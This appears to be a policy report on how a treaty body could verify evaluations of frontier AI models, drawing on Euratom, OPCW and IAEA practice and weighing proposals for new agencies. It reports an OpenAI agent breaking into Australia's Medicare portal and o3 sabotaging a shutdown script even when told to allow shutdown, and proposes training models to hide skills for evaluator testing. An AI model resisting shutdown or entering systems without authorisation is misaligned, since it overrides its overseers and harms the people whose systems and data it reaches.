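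A nuclear plant in the EU reports its stocks and shipments to the European Commission, which checks the reports and forwards them to the IAEA. The Commission's Euratom inspectors and the IAEA's inspectors often visit together. The IAEA can do part of its job by watching Euratom's inspectors, but it may also take its own measurements. In 1992 the two organisations agreed to stop duplicating each other's work. They share cameras, seals and laboratories, and one inspector can carry out a task for both, but each organisation draws its own conclusions. Only Euratom can penalise a company. In 1990 the Commission put a German fuel manufacturer under outside administration for four months because it had exported enriched uranium in breach of the rules.

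For AI, a national evaluator and the treaty body would agree on a test program, run it once on the developer's machines and each keep the full logs, so the developer would face one test instead of two. The treaty body would also see how hard the national team had tried to elicit the model's abilities, which is difficult to judge from a written report. But this arrangement needs the most staff, and the treaty bodies have almost no AI testers. The nuclear version works because Euratom's inspectors have a legal right to enter. If a national AI evaluator can enter only at the developer's invitation, the treaty body's staff will need an invitation too.

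### Accreditation, as with the OPCW's laboratories

The OPCW's samples are analysed by designated laboratories, most of which belong to governments and universities. To be designated, a laboratory needs accreditation under the international standard for testing laboratories and good results in three proficiency tests in a row. For each test, an experienced laboratory adds chemicals relevant to the Chemical Weapons Convention to materials such as soil or water, and the candidates have 15 days to report what they find. A candidate earns an A for identifying every chemical and a B for missing one. It needs at least two As and a B across the three tests, and it fails if it reports a chemical that is not there. The OPCW suspends designated laboratories whose later results fall short.

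In a real investigation, OPCW staff split each sample and send the parts to at least two laboratories under code numbers. They add blank samples and control samples containing a known chemical, without saying which is which. If a laboratory finds poison in a blank, the OPCW knows not to rely on its other results. The control samples can confuse outsiders. After the Salisbury attack in 2018, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said a Swiss laboratory had found signs of BZ, an incapacitating agent, in the samples. The OPCW explained that its staff had put a precursor of BZ into a control sample.

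An AI treaty body could examine evaluators in much the same way. Its staff could train a model to hide a particular skill, give each candidate team that model and an ordinary one, and designate the teams that found the skill in the correct model. In important cases, two designated evaluators from different countries would test the same model without seeing each other's results. The treaty body would need a small expert staff rather than a large testing department. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), scientists from China and the West made a related proposal that governments work towards recognising one another's safety rules.

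The comparison with chemistry is limited because nobody knows everything a frontier model can do, whereas the people who prepare a soil sample know exactly what they put in it. An evaluator could find every planted skill and still miss a real one that the treaty body had never thought of. A well-known model is also hard to disguise, because an experienced tester will often recognise its style and know who made it.

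### Comparing reports, as with national authorities

Every member of the Chemical Weapons Convention names a national authority to deal with the OPCW. Companies that make or trade in the listed chemicals report to this authority, which combines their figures into the country's declaration. OPCW staff then compare the declarations. If one state declares exports of 40 tonnes of a chemical and the buyer's government declares imports of 25 tonnes, the staff ask both governments to explain. These mismatches are common and usually have mundane causes, such as different ways of counting mixtures.

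This would be the cheapest arrangement for AI and the quickest to start, since national offices could begin by forwarding what they already collect. But a treaty body would often have nothing to compare. A shipment of chemicals has a seller and a buyer, whereas an unreleased model may have only one outside tester. In December 2024 American and British government testers both examined OpenAI's o1 before its release, but NIST, the US standards agency, describes their tests as "separate but complementary", so a treaty body could not have checked one set of scores against the other.

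### What national offices can demand

All three arrangements depend on what national offices can get from developers.

| Office or law | Can officials compel access to a model? | What they can get |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Yes, for models on the EU market | Documents, the model, source code if necessary |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | What developers agree to provide |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | No | What developers agree to provide |
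| California's SB 53 | No | Published safety frameworks, incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No | Published safety frameworks, incident reports |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | No | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Yes, for services to the Chinese public | Security assessments, information on training data and algorithms |

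The European Commission's AI Office has the broadest powers. Under the AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint outside experts to do so, either to investigate a systemic risk or to check whether the developer complies when its documents leave that unclear. If a developer refuses, the Commission has been able since August 2026 to fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a model off the market. The office has some practical experience, as it was one of three that ran hacking tests in an international exercise, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). But the act does not cover military AI, and the Commission would find it much harder to reach a model that a company uses only inside its American offices.

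Britain's institute has more testing experience than most governments but no legal right to access a model. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, is in the same position. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI's instructions are to develop guidelines and help industry write voluntary standards. IFP, an American think tank, wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and the authority to advise senior officials and AI companies directly, but CAISI still could not require a company to let it test a model.

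The binding American rules come from states: California, New York and Illinois. California gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York will give them 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. But the US Constitution forbids states to conclude treaties, so a treaty body would have to deal with the federal government, which can test models only with developers' consent. Congress would probably have to pass a law before the United States could promise a treaty body access, as it did in 1998 for the Chemical Weapons Convention.

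Chinese officials can demand more of AI companies than American officials can, but they have mostly focused on content rather than help with weapons. Since 2023 companies have had to pass a security assessment before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. The national standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and most of the 31 risks it lists concern content, such as political subversion, discrimination and copyright infringement. Chinese researchers do test for help with weapons, notably at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute. In 2025 several institutions formed the China AI Safety and Development Association, the counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, but it has no regulatory powers. In China, as in the United States, the expertise and the legal authority that a treaty body would need therefore belong to different institutions.

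### Three joint exercises

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science consists of government testing bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Since the network was founded in November 2024, its members have published three joint exercises, which are the best evidence so far of how national evaluators might work together.

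For the pilot, American, British and Singaporean testers ran Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with public weights, on public question sets. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as the group then called itself, reported that the testers' initial scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, were 89.9% for Singapore, 94.8% for Britain and 96.4% for America. The testers exchanged code and transcripts and traced the gap to differences in how their software read answers and in the answer length it allowed. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

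On a reading test, British testers scored the model at 73.3 out of 100, Singaporean testers at 77.5 and American testers at 82.7. The Americans had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent more time refining their instructions. No team had made a mistake, so no correction could remove the disagreement. If a treaty had set a threshold of 80, only the American result would have triggered a duty.

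The February 2025 exercise tested safeguards. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore's testers ran Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages, while other members translated prompts and marked answers. On average, human markers judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. A third model also marked the answers, and it disagreed with the human markers in 18.9% of Japanese cases and 15% of Telugu ones. It was often too lenient with answers that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful help.

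In July 2025 the members moved on to testing AI agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on two sets of tests. Singapore led one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. One model passed about 46% of them and the other about 23%, although some failures came from poor tool use rather than unsafe behaviour. The human markers sometimes disagreed, for example about whether it was acceptable for an agent to send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. The two automatic markers disagreed with the human markers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the marker and the language.

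Britain led the other set of tests, in which its testers, the EU AI Office and Australia gave two open models 119 hacking puzzles. The better model solved about two-thirds of the easier puzzles and the other just over half, but both solved only about a tenth of the harder ones. Four of ten attempts at one puzzle failed because it referred to a file that did not exist. Doubling the budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens made almost no difference, but the British institute later saw large gains from bigger budgets with newer models.

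The published accounts also differ. Seah and colleagues found that "Model E" got worse when testers raised its temperature, which makes answers more random, while "Model F" hardly changed. The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary of the same work, reports the reverse. The slip is harmless here, but a treaty body that only compared reports would have to catch many like it without having seen the tests.

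The members chose these exercises to improve their methods, and none covered chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The pilot's testers also agreed on their mathematics scores within weeks because they trusted one another enough to share code and full transcripts, which rival governments would hesitate to do.

### Shared principles without China

In February 2026 the network published eight principles, which the AI Security Institute sets out. Evaluators should:

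- state what an evaluation is for;
- describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them;
- decide whether they want a model's best performance or its ordinary performance;
- check the quality of their work, for example by reading transcripts;
- report each evaluation separately;
- explain the main results to non-specialists;
- show how uncertain and how general the results are;
- consider different languages and cultures.

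A treaty body could adopt all of these now, but they do not include a pass mark or a required test. NAAIMES followed them in July with more detailed guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which covers existing tests that software can score. It leaves out agents, red-teaming, trials with human participants and the interpretation of results, which a capability threshold would depend on most. The members plan to work on agents next, according to the AI Security Institute.

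The network dropped the word "safety" from its name in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its guidance could save treaty negotiators a lot of technical work. But China, the home of the best open-weight models, is unlikely to join soon, because NIST says the United States takes part to promote practices that, among other things, "counter authoritarian influence". Chinese officials would then have good reason to reopen rules that their rivals had written without them.

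### One model from test to notification

Suppose a treaty relies on accredited national evaluators and sets its threshold for chemical weapons at an uplift of 10 points out of 100 over a search engine. A company in California has trained a model called Heron.

The developer registers Heron with the US national authority and supplies a hash of the model's weights, which the authority passes to the treaty body. This step fails if the developer keeps a stronger version for its own engineers and does not register it.

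CAISI's testers then examine Heron with its safeguards off. Under current law they need the company's consent, and the company may offer two weeks when the testers want two months. They find an uplift of 12 points, with a 95% range from 7 to 17, so the true figure could be on either side of the threshold. Unless the treaty specifies whether the best estimate or the whole range counts, lawyers will argue over which to use, and the company will have to wait to sell Heron.

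Next, the testers show their draft to the developer, as the American and British teams did with o1. The developer may point out a real error, such as a missing file, or it may press for more favorable wording. CAISI should keep a record of the developer's comments and of every change, so that the treaty body can tell which happened.

The treaty body now asks a second evaluator, say Japan's, to repeat the trial on the model version with the same hash, without telling it the American result. Export rules may delay the Japanese team's access. If the team finds an uplift of only 6 points, the treaty body has to compare the two protocols and may discover that the Japanese participants had less practice with the model. Joint testing would avoid this step because the treaty body's staff would have been present at the American trial. If the treaty body only collected reports, it would learn of the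 result only when the US government chose to send it.

Once the results are settled, the US national authority notifies the treaty body. The notice contains the hash, the threshold, both scores with their ranges, and an outline of the method, but no questions or transcripts. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends this kind of layered sharing, with a safe summary for the public, more detail for governments and other trusted bodies, and details of vulnerabilities for the developer. Washington would be most tempted to stall at this point, because it would be telling its rivals that an American company has a model worth stealing, but a fixed deadline would at least make the delay visible.

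Finally, the treaty body informs the other members, and the national authority makes sure the developer has added the safeguards the treaty requires. Three weeks later the developer updates Heron, and whether the whole process starts again depends on the treaty's rule on retesting.

### When an AI agent causes trouble abroad

A treaty could also require governments to warn one another about incidents. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed.

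| Date (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | An internal agent without the usual safeguards, researching medical spending, breaks into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach during a review of billions of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address where the public can report security flaws |
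| 11 September | Staff at the agency that runs Medicare notice the email |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's own AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |

The public found out a few days later (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and offered to help work out how developers and governments should disclose such incidents. Australia has belonged to the evaluators' network since 2024, but the network exists to improve testing methods, not to pass on warnings.

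The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident covers accidents that may spread dangerous radiation across a border. Governments negotiated it quickly after the explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, which the Soviet government did not acknowledge publicly until workers at a Swedish power plant had detected the radiation two days later. The convention entered into force that October. It requires the state where an accident happened to notify the countries at risk "forthwith", either directly or through the IAEA. The state must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and later what it knows about the cause and likely spread. Every party names a contact point for these warnings, and the IAEA keeps its own open day and night.

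Under an AI version of the convention, OpenAI would have reported the breach to the US national authority instead of writing to a public inbox, and the authority would have alerted the treaty body and Australia's contact point. Counting from 12 August, the warning would have arrived 26 days earlier than it did under New York's 72-hour limit, or two weeks earlier under California's 15-day limit. Neither deadline would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach. A convention would therefore also have to require developers to monitor their agents, because the victim of a quiet break-in may never notice it, whereas radiation sets off instruments in neighbouring countries.

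Negotiators would also have to decide what counts as an incident. California's definition mostly covers death, injury and catastrophic risk, so it probably would not include the Medicare breach. If the definition included every unauthorised access, the contact points could receive too many trivial reports to handle. A sensible middle course would be to report any case in which an agent enters another country's government systems or critical infrastructure without permission. The warning should go to the affected state first, because publishing it immediately would reveal a vulnerability before anyone had fixed it. Governments would have their own reason to comply, since a prompt warning helps to show that a break-in was an accident rather than an attack. Incident reporting would be among the easiest AI work for a treaty body to start, because it requires neither access to weights nor agreement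 on a capability threshold.

### Captured evaluators and conflicting results

Regulatory capture happens when an office that should oversee an industry ends up serving it. AI evaluators are vulnerable because many of them have access to unreleased models only for as long as developers allow it, and their staff can earn far more at the companies they test. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) raises the concern that testers who depend on a company's resources may avoid awkward findings even if nobody censors them. Governments can have the same conflict of interest. NIST says that CAISI will "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, and those interests surely include the success of American AI companies.

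Accreditation would help somewhat to keep national evaluators rigorous and independent of developers. Proficiency tests could expose a team that had stopped testing thoroughly, and a second evaluator from another country would have less reason to protect the developer. A legal right of access to the models would help more, because a developer could not withdraw it after an evaluator published a bad result. A treaty could oblige every party to give its national evaluator that right, which might well improve the testing of frontier models more than anything the treaty body did itself.

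A foreign evaluator could also be biased in the opposite direction. Chinese testers might exaggerate the danger of an American model to delay its release, and American testers might do the same to a Chinese one. Critics could then say that conflicting results make the whole system useless, though some of the differences would be within the margin of error. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, for which the 95% range runs from 74% to 89%. Another team's score of 87% would be consistent with that result.

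Real conflicts between results are easier to resolve for some tests than for others. If one team gets a model to break into a practice network and another fails, the success counts for more, provided that the transcript shows no cheating and a third team can repeat it. The treaty body would then not have to decide which team to trust. Conflicts between trials with human participants are harder to resolve, because each result is an average and there is no single success to reproduce. For these, the treaty should call for combining the results or running a larger trial, rather than simply adopting the higher number.

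### States without an evaluator

Most countries have no office that can test a frontier model. IDinsight's *Governing AI takeaways from the 2026 AI for Good Global Summit* (2026) reports that officials at UN meetings in Geneva in 2026 repeatedly said they lacked a dependable way to evaluate the AI systems in front of them. Officials from countries without such an office might reasonably see accreditation as a way for a few rich countries to certify one another.

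The network's exercises give this objection some support. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, wrote ten fraud tasks for the July 2025 tests, but Singapore's team ran them and supplied the scoring tools. Canada has no documented runs either, so lack of money cannot be the whole explanation. The automatic markers were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Most speakers of Telugu and Hindi live in India, which is not a member.

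Not every state needs its own testers. Few of the OPCW's 193 members have a designated laboratory, and most of the others accept the results because two laboratories must analyse each sample without knowing what OPCW staff have added. A country with no frontier developer would have few models to declare. It would mainly need timely warnings, some influence over which dangers and languages evaluators test, and help when a model causes harm there.

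For countries that want to do more, Adan and colleagues recommend getting direct access to models, leading at least one part of each joint exercise, and securing multi-year funding. Kenya's institute already has permanent staff and a multi-year mandate, but no publicly documented computing resources of its own. Neighbouring countries could share the cost of an evaluator, as Euratom's members share inspectors. Argentina and Brazil also have a joint agency, set up in 1991, to inspect each other's nuclear material, and the IAEA works with it much as it does with Euratom.

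## An existing body, a new body or neither

In September 2026 the leaders of about twenty countries asked UN members to consider an international institution that would act when AI models become dangerously capable. They did not say whether an existing treaty body should do this. Some researchers would rather create a new agency, and others hope for a deal between the United States and China. National evaluators could also continue their work without a treaty, and some critics oppose any arms control for AI.

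### Where governments stand

The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) has the support of leaders from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, and of the president of the European Commission. They want mandatory testing before release, enough access for qualified outside evaluators, and shared reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "build on existing international mechanisms" and explore an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. Such an institution could leave all testing to national evaluators and start work only after a worrying result.

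The Dutch government published the text a day later, with 21 countries signed on, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The United States and China, where most frontier models are made, had not signed, and neither had Britain, France, Japan or India. Not signing does not always mean opposition, though. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20, the group of major economies.

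Britain, France and Japan signed a declaration in Paris on 9 November, along with six other countries and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), the signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and agreed to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. They saw a role for the existing network of national evaluators and did not mention the IAEA or the OPCW. The companies will support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves a lot to their judgement. An earlier version of the text, the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as areas for quick results. The next day's version adds verification to that list but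 does not specify who would verify what.

*AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the talks, but that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration was too weak. The American government has been unenthusiastic about such agreements for some time. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) quotes Vice President JD Vance at a Paris summit in February 2025: "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety". Bessent's presence suggests that the government now wants at least to hear the discussion.

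China has started its own organisation. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) reports that 29 countries, including Russia and Brazil, signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. China says the body will promote cooperation and global governance in AI. Stan mentions no power to test models, demand documents or inspect developers, so for now the organisation looks more like a forum than a treaty body like the IAEA.

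The United Nations and the government of Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. Before the summit, a UN scientific panel published a brief advising countries that they can use or adapt other people's models instead of building frontier models themselves (Xinhua, *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity*, 2026). Countries that take this advice will depend on evaluations done by others.

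A day after the summit, Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported that Guterres wanted a "globally inclusive framework" for managing AI risks within a year. That is vaguer than the IAEA-style agency he favoured in 2023. The deadline is also later than the one sought in September 2025 by more than 200 scientists, politicians and AI company staff, who asked for an agreement on "red lines" by the end of 2026, according to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025). Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will inherit the new deadline. One candidate for the post wanted AI to be regulated in a similar way to nuclear weapons, according to AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026).

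### An existing body in its own field

The United States and China already belong to both the OPCW and the IAEA, an advantage that no new organisation could match quickly. The OPCW would help to test models only for chemical-weapons capabilities, and the IAEA only for nuclear-weapons capabilities. Neither needs a new treaty to give advice, and both employ people who know where a weapons programme is likely to go wrong.

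Rafael Grossi, who runs the IAEA, is unenthusiastic about AI oversight in general. "I am not a big supporter of what some call AI governance," he said in a July interview published in Russian by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti (*Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом*, 2026). He thought it almost impossible to understand what was happening with algorithms in Russia, China and the United States, and asked how anyone could put it all "in one bag" and pretend to manage it. He preferred a practical approach with some common criteria, and wanted to work with the leading AI companies, as the IAEA works with the Russian nuclear company Rosatom, to get "certain minimum guarantees".

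The headline's claim that Grossi opposes global control of AI goes further than the article's text. The common criteria and company guarantees he describes are roughly what a modest evaluation system would consist of. But he did not offer the IAEA for the work, and he is already dealing with an unresolved crisis in Iran.

A serious risk of this option is that a dispute over AI could damage these bodies' existing work. Suppose OPCW chemists reported that a new American model taught novices to make nerve agents. The US government, whose unpaid contributions already account for much of the OPCW's budget shortfall, might withhold more, leaving less money for inspections of chemical plants. Russia never accepted the 2018 vote that let OPCW staff name those behind chemical attacks in Syria, and a vote on AI could divide the members again. The evaluations would also have gaps, because no existing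 body has a mandate that covers cyberattacks or loss of control over AI.

Supporters could reply that the OPCW's chemists could write test questions and mark anonymous answers without judging any model, and the national evaluator would publish the result under its own name. That would keep the OPCW out of most quarrels. But it would also make the OPCW a contractor for national evaluators, which would do little to reassure a government that distrusted American testers.

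### A new agency

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency that would set safety standards, monitor and inspect developers, and share the benefits of AI. The last role is modelled on the IAEA, which has promoted civil nuclear technology since it was founded. Belfield would build the agency in five phases, starting with work that national institutes were about to do anyway.

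| Phase | Belfield's plan in 2024 | Situation in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | National institutes evaluate the next generation of frontier models | The British and American institutes test some models, with developers' consent |
| 2 | The institutes share data and test models together | Three joint exercises and published guidance |
| 3 | Governments agree on thresholds and safeguards at AI summits | A promise of a common framework in Paris, but no shared limits |
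| 4 | Monitors compare what companies do with what they promised, and try out remote monitoring | No international monitoring |
| 5 | Auditors try out inspections of data centres | Small pilots of some of the tools |

The first two phases have gone roughly as Belfield hoped, but they are the easy ones, because no government has to give anything up until the third.

Belfield answers three common criticisms of the nuclear comparison. The first is that governments agreed on the danger of nuclear weapons in 1957 but do not agree on the danger of AI. Belfield replies that evaluations will supply the missing evidence. The second is that software is intangible. Belfield replies that training is tangible and that its supply chain is narrower than the nuclear one. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide make each dual-use good on the nuclear suppliers' control list, while many steps in making AI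 chips have only one to three manufacturers. The third is that the IAEA has already failed. Belfield replies that most assessments find it remarkably successful at building agreement on safeguards, promoting nuclear energy and monitoring for violations.

The answer about training is the least certain. Belfield assumes that better models will keep needing more compute, and says the case for the plan would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly or developers learned to train models across many sites. Researchers expect both to happen to some extent. An agency that monitors training would also miss most of what people do with a finished model.

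Belfield proposes using access to chips to persuade countries to join. Under a companion treaty, a country could import advanced AI chips only if the agency had certified its regulation. The scheme would begin with a registry and a unique number for every chip, followed by random audits. It would put real pressure on countries that buy their chips abroad, but almost none on the United States, whose companies design the best ones. China might find the offer attractive if Washington lifted its export controls in return, much as Iran accepted inspections for relief from sanctions, but the United States would then give up its strongest source of leverage.

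Andersson Sundén and colleagues also want a new organisation, and they base their argument on past arms-control treaties. They use data from the Alva Myrdal Centre in Uppsala on 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. An inspector can work for one of the parties, for an organisation that the treaty creates, or for one that already exists. Multilateral treaties used an organisation's inspectors in 47.4% of cases, compared with 4.9% for bilateral treaties. These inspectors also used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as the parties' own inspectors did.

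Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore conclude that an AI treaty with many members needs a purpose-built inspectorate, and they do not advocate putting the IAEA on "extra 'AI' duty". The new organisation would deal with industry as the OPCW does and monitor from a distance as the CTBTO does. It would continuously monitor power grids, chip exports and patterns in cloud computing, and send inspectors when something looked odd. Unusual use of computing could automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no government would have to accuse another. Reluctance to make such accusations is the main reason no government has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. However, governments would have to agree in advance that a sensor reading can give foreign inspectors access to their data centres.

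The Uppsala figures are better evidence for using an institution than for creating a new one, because the 47.4% includes both new and existing organisations. The governments that wrote the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave its inspections to the IAEA, which was already eleven years old. More than half of the multilateral mechanisms had no institutional inspectors. The sample is also effectively smaller than the number of mechanisms, because each treaty contributes three on average and negotiators borrow from earlier treaties. The figures do not measure whether the agreed mechanisms worked, and they leave out failed negotiations, such as those over the biological weapons protocol in 2001. The data end in the year of the Iran nuclear deal, before the United States left it and before the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired.

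The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit whose researchers expect superintelligence built with today's methods to cause human extinction, has proposed a far more drastic plan. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and set up an International Superintelligence Agency. Like the OPCW, the agency would have a conference of all members, an executive council and a technical secretariat. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats on the 15-member executive council but no veto.

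Developers would need the agency's approval for any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, but a run would be approved automatically if the agency didn't respond within 30 days. During such a run, the agency could demand copies of the model, and it could order a pause if it saw "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". Of all the proposals here, this one gives a treaty body the clearest right to evaluate a model. It also addresses the slowness of treaties by letting the director-general change a compute threshold immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. By comparison, the Chemical Weapons Convention gives members 90 days to object to a technical change.

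Within 120 days, every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 together in 2025, would have to move to a site that the agency monitors. The countries with frontier developers would lose most of what they are now competing for. The drafters accept this because they think the alternative is extinction, but few governments will agree unless they are just as frightened. The drafters also say that they don't know international law well and that their numbers are guesses.

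### The United States and China inspecting each other

If only two countries have frontier developers worth inspecting, the bilateral figure in the Uppsala data is more relevant, and it favours mutual inspection. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, is a later version of the institute's plan. It keeps the limit of 10²⁴ operations but starts with an executive council of just the United States and China, which other powers could join later. Each of the two would do its own checking, and a small council could change the rules quickly.

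Mutual inspection would also avoid the need to build up trust in an international staff. American officials would believe American testers' results on a Chinese model, and Chinese officials would believe their own testers' results on an American one. But if the Americans reported that a Chinese model had crossed a threshold and Beijing denied it, there would be no third party to repeat the test. Inspections would also depend on relations between the two rivals. Russia refused to resume New START inspections during its dispute with the United States over Ukraine. International inspectors can lose access too, as the IAEA's have in Iran.

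This plan depends on other countries following its rules. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together without enforcing the rules elsewhere, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years. They therefore propose offering other countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and imposing sanctions if that failed. The leaders who signed the September statement wanted countries in all regions to have access to "trusted evaluation". Under this plan, those countries would instead get rules from the two biggest AI powers, neither of which signed the statement.

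Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead, that inspections might leak secrets, and that the agreement could open some paths to authoritarian rule, though they think fewer than the present course does. They also say that the political will does not exist yet. The title of a briefing from Brookings, an American think tank, suggests there was little sign of it in the summer of 2026 (*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026).

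### Networks of national evaluators

Governments could also keep relying on national evaluators, which already test models and can deepen their cooperation through simple agreements. On 12 November 2026 Britain and Norway agreed that the UK AI Security Institute and its counterpart, AI Norway, would share good practice in testing and exchange what they know about the capabilities of advanced models. They could do this quickly because the agreement is not binding. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that it "does not create rights or obligations under international or domestic law".

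Voluntary cooperation is weakest when the stakes are high, and more exchanges of good practice won't change that. A developer can turn testers away when it expects a bad result, and a government can leave the network for the same reason. China isn't a member, and it has little reason to believe what its rivals' institutes report about their own companies.

National law could supply some of the legal force the network lacks, as it already does in the EU. Each member could give its own institute a legal right of access to models without waiting for China. Belfield also expects companies to favour common methods, because they do not want their models put through a dozen versions of the same test. If governments eventually set up an agency, it will need tests that several countries have tried and compared, and the network is already producing them.

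Belfield describes a halfway option that Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023. An organisation modelled on the International Civil Aviation Organization would certify countries rather than inspect companies. It would check that a national regulator had the necessary powers and skills, and leave the testing to that regulator. Such a body could be small, but certifying the American or Chinese regulator would do little to reveal a secret model that the regulator itself wanted to hide.

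### No arms control for AI

Dodge and Hochberg reject any treaty of this kind. Their article appeared in July 2026 at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank. They argue that arms control works by counting weapons and capping their number, and that people who apply it to AI are making a category error. AI is an "enabling capability", useful for almost everything. One model can help a lawyer, a gang of fraudsters and a biologist on the same day, and an inspector's inventory would look the same throughout. (Dodge and Hochberg disclose that Claude wrote most of the section where this argument appears.)

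They also expect China to cheat. They argue that American companies would obey a treaty because courts would enforce it, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. China would also gain from any delay, in their view, because it is behind. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's record. They also criticise the nuclear aid programme that led to the IAEA, because some of the technology and trained staff ended up in weapons programmes. They would instead deny chips, manufacturing tools, software and talent to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea while the United States develops AI as fast as it can. They think that, with proper enforcement, the West could keep control of the supply chain for close to ten years.

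Some opponents of a treaty favour export controls instead. They are right that nobody can count capabilities, and the ease of copying weights makes their case stronger. But the treaty proposals mostly rely on counting chips, and export controls also work only if somebody knows where the chips go. As evidence that a treaty would leak, these opponents cite Singapore's fraud charges against three men over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and the fact that at least eleven Chinese organisations sought access to such chips through cloud services. Both are leaks in export controls, so if they are serious enough to rule out a treaty, they also undermine the case for export controls.

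A capability evaluation doesn't have to cap anything either, since a treaty body could test models on sale and publish the results. Dodge and Hochberg would probably object even to that, because they regard multilateral frameworks for AI as "a diversion at best" and suspect China of using them to write rules in its own favour. The worry about secrets is fair for inspectors inside a company, but much weaker for tests of a product that anyone can buy.

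Compliance with arms-control treaties has been mixed. The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention, but it also destroyed more than 1,800 missiles under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, with American inspectors present. That treaty ended in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of deploying a banned missile.

Their policy also doesn't address the danger from American models. Dodge and Hochberg describe an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. Export controls on China don't prevent this behavior, and they would not have kept an OpenAI agent out of Australia's Medicare portal.

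### How the options compare

| Option | Speed | Scope | Expertise | Neutrality | Would the United States and China join? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
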